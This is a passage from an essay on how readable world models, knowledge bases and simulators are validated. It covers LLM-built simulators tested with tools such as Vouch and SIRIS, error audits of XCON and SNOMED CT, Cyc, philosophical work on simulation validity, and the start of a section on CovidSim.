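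Scores also depend heavily on the choice of measure. A looser comparison, which counts matching features, gave the same 135 models a mean of about 0.72. When Djaffal and colleagues tried their scoring on ten simple human-written models, three scored between 0.68 and 0.78, apparently because of differences in how finely they divided up events.

People would have to judge which differences from the reference are errors. Djaffal and colleagues planned for annotators to read each situation and label features as required, plausible or forbidden, so that legitimate variations would not count as errors. They had not yet done this labeling or measured whether the differences led to worse plans. Their results show that passing the audit is almost no indication of agreement with the reference, but not how many of the models were unfit for use.

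The language models made a different mistake with open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources. Four of the five mostly wrote things that the reference supported, but they left out most of its content, including only 21% to 38%.

Readers may notice some faults only by comparing two models. In one case, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. When a label in the description placed the office in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model with 8 states in which the robot could go straight from analysing evidence to taking action. When the label mentioned the United States and Native Americans, it wrote a chain of 16 states. Both models are short enough to read, but someone who saw only one would not know that the label might have changed the procedure. Djaffal and colleagues generated one model per label, so chance could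 also explain the difference.

### An applicant who finishes in one second

A world model is most useful for questions about things that have not happened. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) had language models write simulators of loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster. They tested these simulators on what-if questions, such as when a case would finish if one worker were away for a morning. The correct answers came from separately written reference simulators.

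In the loan process, every applicant in the records took exactly one day to fill in a form. One simulator read each applicant's time from the records but used the one-day figure from the process description instead. Since the two were always equal, the simulator scored perfectly on its history check. When the test changed one applicant's time to one second, the simulator still allowed a full day for the form, so its predicted time was a day late. It also got the times wrong for other applicants waiting for the same staff.

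Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built a tool called Vouch that tests whether a program correctly handles the kind of change a question asks about. For the loan question, it adds an hour to another applicant's form and runs the simulator again. That applicant's results must change, but everything that happened before the extra hour must stay the same. The faulty simulator's results did not change, so Vouch rejected its answer. The test checks a relation that every correct simulator must satisfy, so it doesn't need a known correct answer for comparison.

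The table shows results for 62 programs written by two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, over 7,056 program-question pairs.

| Check before releasing an answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Only the checks of the software that built the program | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check plus tests of randomly chosen kinds of change | 84.9% | 205 |
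| History check plus tests aimed at the requested change | 80.1% | 5 |

The random tests removed only two more wrong answers than the history check, so Vouch's gain came from its choice of tests. Vouch also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers. Nearly all the improvement came from one of the three systems for building simulators. For the other two, the history check had already left at most five wrong answers. The researchers designed the tests around the same kinds of change that the questions covered, and they don't know how well the method would catch other faults.

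Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 involved changes to the probabilities that decide which route a case takes. Like the time spent on the form, these probabilities never varied in the records. One question asked when a loan case would end if a decision sent 30% of cases one way and 70% the other. Six programs returned the recorded time of about 13 hours, but the correct answer was about 57 hours.

Testing was enough to expose the loan fault. Vouch ran the simulator and compared its outputs, so the same test would have worked on a neural network with the same inputs. The query audits of clinical models work in much the same way. An engineer who reads the code can also find the cause, because she can see that the program never uses the number it has just read, and she can then repair the line. From the failed test alone, she would learn only that she shouldn't trust the answer.

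The readable process description also helped Abdul-Muumin and colleagues design the test. They needed to know that the time spent on the form was a separate quantity that could change, and which results should depend on it, and they got both from the written rules. An explicit description can therefore help people test a program even if nobody reads the program itself.

In the same study, Claude Haiku read each program along with the written rules and the records, and decided whether to trust the program without knowing what the question would be. It approved 76% of the answers, and 160 of those were wrong. Rejecting the same number of answers at random would have left about 212 wrong ones, so reading helped only modestly. When Haiku also saw the question and the proposed answer, the share of wrong answers among those it approved fell from 3.3% to 0.6%, on a smaller sample. A reader apparently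 does much better when checking for a particular use than when looking for anything that might be wrong. Vouch still did better than Haiku when both approved the same number of answers. Claude Sonnet, a stronger reader, approved no wrong answers among 101 and kept more correct ones than Vouch, but that sample contained at most four wrong answers.

In another version of the test, the researchers added one worker to a group of staff in the loan and pharmacy processes. Nearly half of the programs' answers were then wrong. All the programs failed the history check under the new rules, so Vouch rejected everything. Haiku did better by working out its own answer from the revised description. When only the program answers that agreed with Haiku's were released, they covered nearly half of the questions, and none were wrong.

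### When AI systems read the source

A checker who finds an error must also decide whether it matters. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested in *SIRIS* whether AI systems can make that judgment. They changed one calculation in a simulator of the computers that run language models. In one version, for example, data transfers that should share a network connection each had their own. The simulator then recommended one of four designs for a given workload.

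The researchers built 29 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair had the same error and recommendation but different workloads. The recommendation was still right for one workload, but for the other a different design did better in the original simulator. An AI system that always followed the faulty simulator would get 50% right, and so would one that spotted every error but never changed its choice.

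Thirteen language models attempted each problem three times. They could read the simulator's code, settings and predictions, but could not run it. GPT-6 Astra got 95% right and GPT-6.1 Sol 86%, while the other eleven models scored between 49% and 67%. The models identified the error in 1,238 of 2,262 conversations, but still chose the wrong design in 319 of those. GPT-6 Astra identified the error every time, but in seven of its eight wrong answers it abandoned a recommendation that was sound despite the error.

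Hwang and colleagues also tested whether an instruction to read the relevant code would help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had rarely opened the faulty code before making its first choice. With the instruction it nearly always did, and it identified the error in 166 of 174 conversations, up from 112. It correctly replaced 59 of 87 bad recommendations, up from 34, but kept only 60 good ones, down from 76. Its overall accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna also noticed more errors but made slightly worse decisions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which already read the code, hardly changed. The instruction told the models to check whether the simulator matched its specification, which may have made them suspect a mismatch.

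A smaller experiment compared models that could see inside the simulator with models that saw only its predictions. The table combines its two rounds.

| What the language models received | Good recommendations kept, of 120 | Bad recommendations correctly replaced, of 120 | Pairs with both right, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 104 | 13 | 3 |
| Predictions, code, settings and run records | 108 | 71 | 61 |
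| The same, plus advice to ask whether the error affects all designs equally | 119 | 75 | 74 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that a readable simulator is easier to check. The AI systems caught more than half of the bad recommendations when they had the simulator's contents, but almost none when they had only its predictions. They could not send the simulator their own queries, however, so this test favours readability more than a comparison with a proper query audit of an opaque model would. The last row suggests that advice on how to judge an error's importance may be more useful than an instruction to read.

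The errors in *SIRIS* were also relatively easy to find by reading. Each simulator had a single changed calculation, and the models had a written specification that the code contradicted. The test did not cover faults in the specification itself.

### Errors in the written physics

In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the description instead. They modelled an electrode that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Researchers wrote a plain-text guide with every equation, constant and numerical method, and Claude turned it into a program in five stages. With the finished guide, the programs agreed closely with one another and with an existing model in COMSOL, a commercial simulation package, differing from COMSOL by an average of 0.7% of the peak current. This system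 is far more complicated than the small worlds of Schwoebel and colleagues, so a strong language model with detailed instructions can evidently write a large model correctly.

For the test, the researchers made four copies of a nearly finished guide and put one error in each. They told Claude Opus 4.8 to build exactly what the guide specified and to log any discrepancy, without telling it that the guide contained an error.

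| Planted error | Symptom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A flow with the wrong sign | The equations could not be solved | Claude found it |
| Wrong units in a formula | Transport coefficients thirty times too high | Claude found it |
| A term missing from a conservation law | The calculation broke down | Claude found it after a hint |
| A missing correction for diffusion through porous material | Almost none | Nobody found it |

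Claude found the sign error and the unit error without help, and each contradicted another part of the guide. The guide consistently omitted the porosity correction, so no part of it contradicted the omission. One diagnostic value was at the edge of its expected range, but Claude explained it away using a figure that the omission had distorted.

The history check missed this error for a different reason than in the loan example. The program adjusted some of its constants to fit experimental data, which hid the mistake. The finished model still matched the measured currents, but its constant for reaction speed was 41% lower than in every other build. Such a model would probably mislead someone designing an electrode with different pores, because the wrong constant makes up for the missing correction only in the electrode that supplied the data.

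A human reviewer approved each stage but looked only at plots of the results, not at the code. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an expert reader would have found the missing correction. An electrochemist who read the guide's formula for diffusion might have noticed at once that it ignored the porous material, just as the plant operator noticed the rule about the valve. The experiment does show that making a model readable doesn't help if the reviewer checks only its output.

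Readable code helped locate an earlier mistake that nobody had planted. One version of the guide contained two formulas for the same diffusion rate, with results that differed by a factor of 3.54. None of the AI agents mentioned the conflict while building. After a researcher saw that two finished programs predicted different currents, an agent compared their code line by line and traced the difference to the two formulas.

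Comparing several programs takes little effort when a language model writes them. Schwoebel and colleagues compared 30 programs for their small worlds, treating the majority's answer as correct, and identified every error without a false alarm. They warn that this method fails when most of the programs share a mistake. This happened during the electrochemical project, when five of six early programs had the same sign error because the guide had not specified the direction of a flow. The researchers noticed because those programs failed to run properly. If the programs had instead shared a consistent error, like the missing porosity correction, they would have run well and agreed with one another.

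Castro and colleagues conclude that catching such an error requires an outside reference, such as an independent model or a measurement not used in the fitting. Their reference was the COMSOL model, which drew on three earlier studies of similar devices. A developer who uses a language model because nobody has yet modelled the system will not have an independent model to compare against.

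## The record of very large knowledge bases

One person could read most of the programs in these tests from beginning to end, but nobody could read an entire model of a national health service or a power grid. The closest thing to a long trial of such a model is the history of knowledge bases, which are collections of facts and rules, written in a formal language, from which software draws conclusions. Some contain hundreds of thousands of statements, and people have maintained them for decades. Each statement may be easy to read, but there are too many for anyone to read them all.

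Most knowledge bases classify things or choose a design rather than predict the results of an action, so they are not quite world models. They are still useful for testing the premise that experts find the errors in a system by reading its parts.

### Six thousand rules for assembling computers

In the late 1970s, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in so many combinations of parts that someone had to work out which cabinets, cables and boards each order needed and where they would go. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, then invited the researcher John McDermott to build an AI system. His system R1, later called XCON, consisted of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In 1980 it had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components. By 1987, according to Soloway,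 Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year.

That is about 3,100 changes a year, or a dozen every working day. Many of them must have reflected new products rather than mistakes, since Wright (1993) reports DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed each year. A rule that was correct when written could become false within months. If auditors had taken a year to read all the rules at a steady pace, about a quarter of the rules they had approved would have changed by the time they finished.

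The rules also affected one another in ways that were hard to see. The software stored the order and the half-finished configuration in a shared memory and checked every rule's conditions against it. A rule whose conditions held could fire and change the memory, which might trigger or block other rules. If several rules could fire at once, the software chose among them using general preferences, such as favoring the rule with more specific conditions.

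Suppose an old rule puts the disk controller in the first free slot. A programmer adds a rule for a new network card, and because its conditions are more specific, it fires first and takes that slot. The controller ends up in the next cabinet, where its cable doesn't reach. Both rules are sensible, and the programmer never changed the one that now gives a bad result. Someone checking the rules one at a time has 6,200 to read, but those rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs don't interact, but nobody can tell from reading a single rule which others it interacts with.

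XCON still worked well. Middlesex University reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and that it saved an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained a mistake. DEC could have measured a neural network's accuracy in the same way, by checking finished configurations. But because XCON's rules were readable, DEC's engineers could also look for the rule that caused a bad order and change it.

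This advantage shrank as the number of rules grew. Soloway and colleagues call the performance of XCON, also called R1, satisfactory but report that the system was becoming harder to change. Wright writes that the most serious drawback to emerge after DEC began using it in 1981 was the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid.

Part of the difficulty was that the rules left some of XCON's knowledge implicit. For example, the order in which it did things depended on how the rules happened to interact. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit", in which programmers state which step of the job a rule belongs to and how the system should choose between competing rules. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the new version of XCON, so they could not measure how much work it saved over years of use.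 DEC continued with the approach, and in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, members of its team look back on a decade of building a core of configuration systems.

Better structure doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe "middle-road" systems, which rely on knowledge that experts have articulated and mostly use ready-made tactics instead of reasoning from first principles. XCON fits this description. If a rule records what an engineer does but not why, a reader can't tell from it when it will stop being right.

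### How losing a finger becomes losing an arm

SNOMED CT is a terminology of medical concepts that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures in a form computers can search. It first appeared in 2002, and according to *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, health care providers in more than fifty countries use it. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, count 370,014 concepts in the September 2023 US edition.

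SNOMED CT's editors can write a definition of a concept instead of placing it in the hierarchy by hand, and a program called a classifier works out which concepts are kinds of which others. Baader, Schulz and colleagues explain in *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?* that the designers chose a very simple logical language, EL, that lets a classifier process the whole terminology in under a minute. But EL is too simple to state that a part of a part is also a part of the whole, so the editors had to work around this.

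They gave each body part three concepts. For the hand, these are the entire hand, a hand part (such as a finger), and the hand structure, which covers both the entire hand and any part of it. The classifier can then follow a chain from the finger to the arm, or "upper limb":

1. The entire finger is a kind of finger structure.
2. A finger structure is a kind of hand part.
3. A hand part is a kind of hand structure.
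4. A hand structure is a kind of upper limb part.
5. An upper limb part is a kind of upper limb structure.

Anything located in the finger is also located in the upper limb structure. This gives the right result for injuries, because an injury to a finger is an injury to the upper limb. But amputating a finger does not amputate the upper limb, so an editor has to define an amputation of the upper limb as one located in the *entire* upper limb.

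Suppose the editor writes "an amputation of the upper limb is an amputation located in the upper limb structure". An amputation of a finger meets this definition, because by the five steps above it is located in the upper limb structure. The classifier therefore makes it a kind of amputation of the upper limb, and a search for patients who have lost an arm will include everyone who has lost a finger. Yet the definition sounds right, and the same wording would be correct for an injury.

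Someone checking the definition would have to remember how the three kinds of concept work and follow the chain. A surgeon who saw the conclusion, "amputation of finger is a kind of amputation of upper limb", would reject it immediately. People find the error more easily when software works out the consequences and displays them, as with the tank rules that put 12,000 litres into a 1,000-litre tank.

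In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider examined how SNOMED CT classified a set of concepts common in patients' records, and found real errors of a similar kind. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, presumably because the pancreas is there, and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen too. It failed to classify a heart attack as ischaemic heart disease (heart disease caused by poor blood supply). They concluded that their own two applications could not rely on the hierarchy without significant changes.

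Most of the errors were systematic, so correcting one faulty pattern could repair many concepts. To find the cause of an error, Rector and his co-authors changed a suspect definition, ran the classifier again, and checked that the wrong conclusion was gone and nothing else had changed unexpectedly. They could not have found or corrected many of the causes without the classifier. A related paper, *Quality assurance of the content of a large DL-based terminology* (2011), recommends starting with the categories above a concept because this takes less effort than going through everything below it.

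A doctor who picks "diabetes" from a list has no reason to think that its formal definition, which is all the software uses, involves the abdomen. When researchers later compared part of SNOMED CT with a draft of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, they found that the formal definitions fitted the ordinary meaning of the names poorly in more than a third of cases. So a knowledge base can seem readable because its names are familiar, even when its definitions mean something else.

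### Experts and crowds

The logic experiments involved few domain experts, but SNOMED CT's auditors have asked experts to judge statements about their own subject. *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement* (Mortensen, Telis and colleagues, 2016) summarises an earlier experiment in which experts and paid online workers judged the same 200 links between concepts. Software turned each link into a sentence, such as "Microcephalus is a kind of disorder of brain", and both groups decided whether it was true. The researchers combined the answers of 25 workers, who earned two cents each, to get the crowd's verdict on each sentence.

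The crowd identified errors in 39 of the SNOMED CT links it checked, or 20%. One wrongly classified "short sleeper" as a kind of brain disorder. The 20% figure doesn't apply to SNOMED CT as a whole, because the researchers chose links that were likely to contain errors.

The original report, *Using the wisdom of the crowds to find critical errors*, gives a kappa of 0.59 for agreement among the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two experts each rejected 40 of the 200 sentences, they would agree on 68% of them by chance alone. A kappa of 0.59 would put their actual agreement 59% of the way from 68% to 100%, or at about 87%. They would disagree about 26 sentences, and only 27 of each expert's 40 rejections would also be on the other's list.

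Two competent readers can produce noticeably different lists of errors even when each statement is short, in plain English and about their own field. An audit by one expert would therefore depend a good deal on who that expert was. The crowd agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.58, and cost about a quarter as much.

The crowd did less well on the Gene Ontology, a knowledge base about genes and cells. Mortensen and colleagues had five experts judge 200 of its links, all of which software had derived from other statements. The experts could change their verdicts after seeing one another's anonymous answers and comments, and at least four of them agreed on each of the 16 errors they identified. Plain sentences and definitions were not enough for crowd workers who didn't know the subject. Their ability to tell right links from wrong ones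 ranged from 0.44 to 0.73 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers suspect that the workers could not look things up as easily, since Gene Ontology concepts had far fewer Google results.

Both experiments used the experts' shared verdict as the correct answer, so neither could reveal a mistake that all the experts made. The experiments also don't show how many errors experts would find if they had to choose where to look.

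Software can help reviewers choose which concepts to check. *Scalable quality assurance for large SNOMED CT hierarchies* used the structure of the concepts about bleeding to predict where errors would cluster. Three experts reviewed 300 concepts and agreed that 87 had errors. The suspect groups contained significantly more errors than a control sample, so the overall error rate of 29% is probably higher than the rate for all bleeding concepts.

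### Errors that stayed for years

Before Rector and his co-authors reported such problems, *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) had identified errors in the hierarchy and places where the hierarchy confused "is a kind of" with "is a part of".

Some errors were even easier to see. Each concept's full name in SNOMED CT ends with a tag, such as "disorder" or "procedure", that shows what sort of thing it is. *Mismatches between major subhierarchies and semantic tags in SNOMED CT* compares these tags with the concepts' places in the hierarchy for every release from January 2003 to January 2017. Almost every release had concepts whose tags didn't match their places, and the number of such concepts rose after July 2012. A short program can list all these mismatches, but the editors' software didn't treat the tags as part of the formal structure.

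Hao and colleagues checked whether errors that experts had confirmed in earlier audits had been corrected. Six studies of releases from 2015 to 2022 had found 812 missing links, and editors had added 368 (45%) of them by September 2023. Another study had found 67 wrong links in the March 2022 release, and 48 were still there eighteen months later. The editors may have made even these corrections in the course of other work rather than in response to the audits.

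To measure the harm each error caused, Hao and colleagues compared searches run with and without the error on the records of about 7 million US patients. The table gives some of their results.

| Link between concepts | Error | Patients found for the broader concept | Patients a correct search would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis of knee is a kind of arthritis of knee | Missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
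| Abrasion of pelvic region is a kind of superficial injury of pelvic region | Missing | 4 | 4,616 |
| Inflammatory carcinoma of breast is a kind of inflammatory disorder of breast | Missing | 60,238 | 60,272 |
| Finding of thought content is a kind of disturbance in content of thought | Wrong | 212,681 | 8 |
| Closed injury of head is a kind of closed wound of head | Wrong | 201,061 | 193,926 |

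A researcher who used the first search to study arthritis of the knee would miss 93% of the patients. With the third error, she would miss 34 of about 60,000. Both errors are single missing links, and the hierarchy doesn't show which one matters.

These errors are good evidence that an error can be visible for years without anyone correcting it. The knee example is a particular problem for the case for readability, because a tester could have found the error without seeing any definitions. The search for arthritis of the knee returned 47,552 patients, but more than 600,000 patients had osteoarthritis of the knee. Osteoarthritis is a kind of arthritis, so the first number should have been at least as large as the second, and two queries would have exposed the error.

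The same record contains the best evidence that readability helps validation. University researchers who had not helped write SNOMED CT could identify the exact link that was wrong and ask a physician to confirm the error. Rector and his co-authors traced the errors they found to particular definitions and patterns. Their study took less than three person-months, even though their tools worked poorly together. They estimated that a small team could thoroughly check the most commonly used part of SNOMED CT in under two years. With a neural network, an outsider might have shown that a search returned the wrong patients, but could not have sent the developers a one-line correction.

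The correction was slow to apply even after it was known. In 2007 Baader and several colleagues proposed replacing the three concepts per body part with a slightly richer language that can state that parts of parts are parts of the whole. It would distinguish two kinds of location, so that an injury to a finger would also count as located in the arm, but the amputation of a finger would have an exact location that doesn't extend to the arm. The classifier would also run faster because it would have fewer concepts to process. But other parts of the terminology used the old concepts, and they found that keeping those parts fully compatible required a rule that a widely used standard language does not allow.

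Fifteen years after the proposal, the new anatomy was still unfinished. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2022 International Edition* (2022), editors were remodelling about 10,000 musculoskeletal concepts and needed better tools before they could release a demonstration. When thousands of hospitals depend on a model, even a well-understood repair can break something they use. An opaque model would have the same problem, so the delay is evidence against large shared models more than against readable ones.

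The record as a whole is stronger evidence that readability helps with repairing errors than that it helps with finding them. In tests, GPT-6 Astra easily found errors in clinical networks but struggled to correct an error without side effects, which supports the same conclusion. However, nobody has maintained an opaque counterpart of SNOMED CT for twenty years, so there is no way to tell whether errors would have lasted longer in one.

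### Checking statements against one another

Douglas Lenat began building Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. It was meant to contain the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1995 he reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements, or around 40 statements per person per working day.

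Cyc's builders found that they could not keep the whole knowledge base free of contradictions. They divided it into contexts called microtheories, each of which should be consistent but may contradict the others. One context can include the claim that vampires don't exist while another, about fiction, includes the claim that Dracula is a vampire. This division is sensible, but it weakens consistency checking because it also permits contradictory claims about how a real valve behaves, as long as they are in different contexts.

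Outsiders have had little opportunity to check Cyc's accuracy. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed out in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents. Lenat's company, Cycorp, released parts of the knowledge base but kept the full version private, so its readability could help only the people who had access to it.

Consistency checks are attractive for large models because software can run them on every statement. If one rule in a tank model has the valve closing when the power fails and another has it opening, a program can report the conflict without any information about valves. It can also list duplicate rules, rules whose conditions can never hold, and situations that no rule covers. But if both rules have the valve closing and the real valve springs open, the program won't detect the error.

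SNOMED CT was written in the basic EL language, which has no way to express "not", so it couldn't contradict itself, however many false statements it contained. The classifier could put the arteries of the foot in the abdomen without reporting an error because no statement ruled this out. In a language that can express "not", an editor could add "no part of the foot is in the abdomen", and the software could then detect the same mistake as a contradiction.

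A check for contradictions works only when a model contains the same information in more than one form. In SNOMED CT, both the tags and the names of concepts repeat some information. Software can use the names to infer that "osteoarthritis of knee" is probably a kind of "arthritis of knee" and flag the absence of a link between them. Hao and colleagues used a name-based method to find 3,228 links that seemed to be missing. An expert checked a random 100 of them and confirmed 89, which suggests that about 2,900 of the links were missing.

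Readable models have this advantage even if nobody reads them in full. The software could compare names with links because people had given the concepts meaningful names, which a network's parameters lack. But the method can't find an error that appears in both the names and the links. If the editors believed that short sleep was always a brain disorder, they might well put that mistake in both the name and the definition.

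### Estimating accuracy from a sample

When a base is too large to read, experts can judge a random sample of its statements and estimate what share is wrong. The usual formula for the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected share of wrong statements, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the expected share is unknown, p = 0.5 is the cautious choice because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points, the sample size is n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 384. Hao and colleagues used this figure to decide how many links to sample for a simulation.

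The sample needed to estimate a knowledge base's error rate hardly depends on the size of the base. A random sample of 384 statements gives a margin of error of about five percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the base holds 370,000 statements or 37 million, so a few experts could assess a base too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. But that margin is of little use if only about 2% of the statements are wrong. To estimate that share to within half a point, the experts would have to judge about 3,012 statements (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²).

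The experts would also have to judge the statements very accurately. If 2% of the statements are wrong, and an expert catches 60% of those but also rejects 5% of the correct ones, she will reject 6.1% of the sample, about three times the true share. A larger sample would not correct this error. Several experts who discuss their disagreements could reduce it, as the five who judged the Gene Ontology did, but each statement would then take more of their time.

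Even an exact estimate of the error rate doesn't locate the errors outside the sample. A base of 370,000 statements with 2% wrong has about 7,400 false ones, and a sample of 3,012 statements would contain about 60 of them. If those 60 come from a few faulty patterns, repairing the patterns may correct many of the rest, but if they are unrelated slips, nearly all the others will remain.

A sample of a knowledge base's statements cannot reveal missing links. An examiner could sample pairs of concepts instead, but SNOMED CT's 370,014 concepts form about 137 billion ordered pairs. If 2,900 links are missing, a random pair has about one chance in 47 million of revealing one. A more practical method would be to pick concepts at random, ask an expert which categories each belongs to, and compare her answers with the hierarchy. This depends on her remembering the categories without a list.

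Sampling statements also gives every error the same weight, although the missing knee link hides more than 600,000 patients and the breast cancer link hides 34. An examiner can correct for this by sampling the searches hospitals run and having experts judge the patients each search returns. Errors then count roughly in proportion to the harm they do, and the examiner can find missing links as well as wrong ones.

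But this is a query audit, and it would work just as well on a neural network that selected the patients. Judging a sample of statements is closer to reading, since an opaque model has no statements to judge, but it is still much like testing an opaque model, because the examiner estimates an error rate from a few cases and assumes that the rest are similar. Unlike with an opaque model, if a search returns the wrong patients, the examiner can trace the result to a definition, change it and run the classifier again, which may also correct searches that were never in the sample.

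## The record of large simulators

SNOMED CT sorts diseases into categories but doesn't predict what will happen if a hospital changes a treatment. Simulators do predict the effects of changes, which makes them world models in the full sense. An epidemic simulator can estimate how many people would die if schools closed, and a climate model can estimate how much the planet would warm if emissions doubled. People wrote their equations and code, so anyone with the source files can read them, but usually the only way to find out what a large simulator predicts is to run it.

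### Readable code with unforeseeable results

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the limits of the human mind. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

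Simulating ten hours of the water tank takes 600 steps, which a patient person could work through on paper. A simulator that updates 60 million people once a day for 800 days makes 48 billion updates. Checking them at one per second would take about 1,500 years, even if every update used the same ten lines of code.

Humphreys uses agent-based simulations, in which many simulated individuals each follow their own rules, to illustrate the problem. The results can contain large-scale patterns that are not written into any rule and that people would not see without running the program. Even after running it, somebody has to recognise the patterns. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

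Humphreys was answering the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who think that simulations raise few new philosophical problems. People can solve the equation for an ordinary pendulum on paper and need a computer for a double pendulum, but Frigg and Reiss see no difference in how the two equations relate to the world. Humphreys replies that applying a model takes more than knowing what its terms mean. Each side has a point that matters for validation. An epidemiologist can check a simulator's figure for how long people carry a virus before they become infectious without running the simulator, but she can't tell from that figure how many deaths it will predict.

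A solution or proof that covers every possible run removes the opacity. The proof that the tank never overflows does this in a few sentences, but large simulators exist mostly because nobody has found one for them. Confidence in an opaque simulator therefore has to come partly from comparing its results with the world. Such a simulator can still be trustworthy, since people also rely on thermometers without knowing how they work.

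### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that comparing a model's predictions with observations can never show that a model of a natural system is true. They give the example of someone who promises, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died, so her statement was incomplete rather than false. People can prove statements in logic and mathematics because those systems are closed, meaning nothing outside them can interfere, but natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, requires values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but geologists measure this in only a few places, and usually on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks of rock.

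If the model's predictions fail, something in it must be wrong, though it may be hard to tell what. Even if they succeed, the model may be wrong, because a different model might have made the same predictions or two errors might have cancelled out. Suppose the tank's pump delivers 22 litres a minute and a crack leaks 2. Rules that set the pump's rate at 20 litres a minute and leave out the crack will match the records perfectly as long as the pump is running and the valve is shut.

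Modellers often adjust a model until it fits the data, which makes a good fit weaker evidence that the model is right. Some hydrologists divide their records in two, tune the model on one half and test it on the other. Oreskes and her co-authors object that the model usually fails this test and that the modellers then tune it again, so the second half of the records becomes part of the tuning. Errors too small to notice over the period of the records can also grow over a much longer one. This was a serious concern for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where models had to support claims about safety far into the future.

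Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions can partly confirm a model, and that more numerous and varied successes make it more likely to be sound. Their argument applies to neural networks as much as to readable simulators, but it also suggests that a reader can find errors that cancel out in the results, because each is still a separate mistake in the model. A technician who measures the pump with a bucket will find that the figure of 20 is wrong, however well the model fits.

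Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists disagreed about whether validation was essential, impossible, or possible only in the sense of showing that a model is invalid. Much of this disagreement depends on what they meant by "validation". In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2013) requires only that a valid model be accurate enough for its intended purpose, under the conditions it is meant for, and says modellers should decide how accurate that is before they start building or soon after. By this standard, the tank model can be valid for preventing overflow even though its drain rule is faulty.

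Sargent divides the work into four parts. The tank examples are illustrations.

| Part | What people check | Usual method | For the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model validation | Whether the theories and assumptions are reasonable for the purpose | Experts read the equations or diagrams, and developers explain them to colleagues | The operator goes through the four rules |
| Computerized model verification | Whether the program carries out the conceptual model correctly | Reading the code and running it | A programmer looks for rounding errors |
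| Operational validation | Whether the results are accurate enough across the intended uses | Running the model | The engineer compares a month of predictions with the sensor's readings |
| Data validity | Whether the data are adequate and correct | Checking the records for outliers and impossible relationships | A technician tests the sensor |

Reading the model is clearly useful in this scheme, mainly in the first two rows. But most of the testing happens in operational validation, where readable and opaque models go through much the same tests. One test is to try extreme conditions, such as a simulated factory with no parts in progress, which should usually produce nothing.

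Sargent's standard is much easier to meet than truth, but it doesn't solve the problem of unobserved conditions. Sargent warns that a model can be accurate in many tested conditions and still be inaccurate in others, and that it is usually impossible to have very high confidence in a model of a system nobody can observe. The standard suits a warehouse model, because the manager can compare its forecasts with what happens each week. A guarantee about actions nobody has tried is more like a forecast for the nuclear waste repository, because there are no results to compare it with yet.

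### CovidSim

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published Report 9. Its epidemic simulator, CovidSim, suggested that up to half a million people in Britain could die of COVID-19 if the government took no measures. The British lockdown began soon afterwards, and many people cited the report as one of the main reasons.

The code was not public at first. Neil Ferguson, who led the work, wrote on Twitter that he had written thousands of lines of undocumented code more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. He added, in posts quoted by the Software Sustainability Institute, that new users would need several days of training and that Microsoft and GitHub were helping to document and restructure the program. Many people read the code once a version was public. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that software engineers called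 it "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

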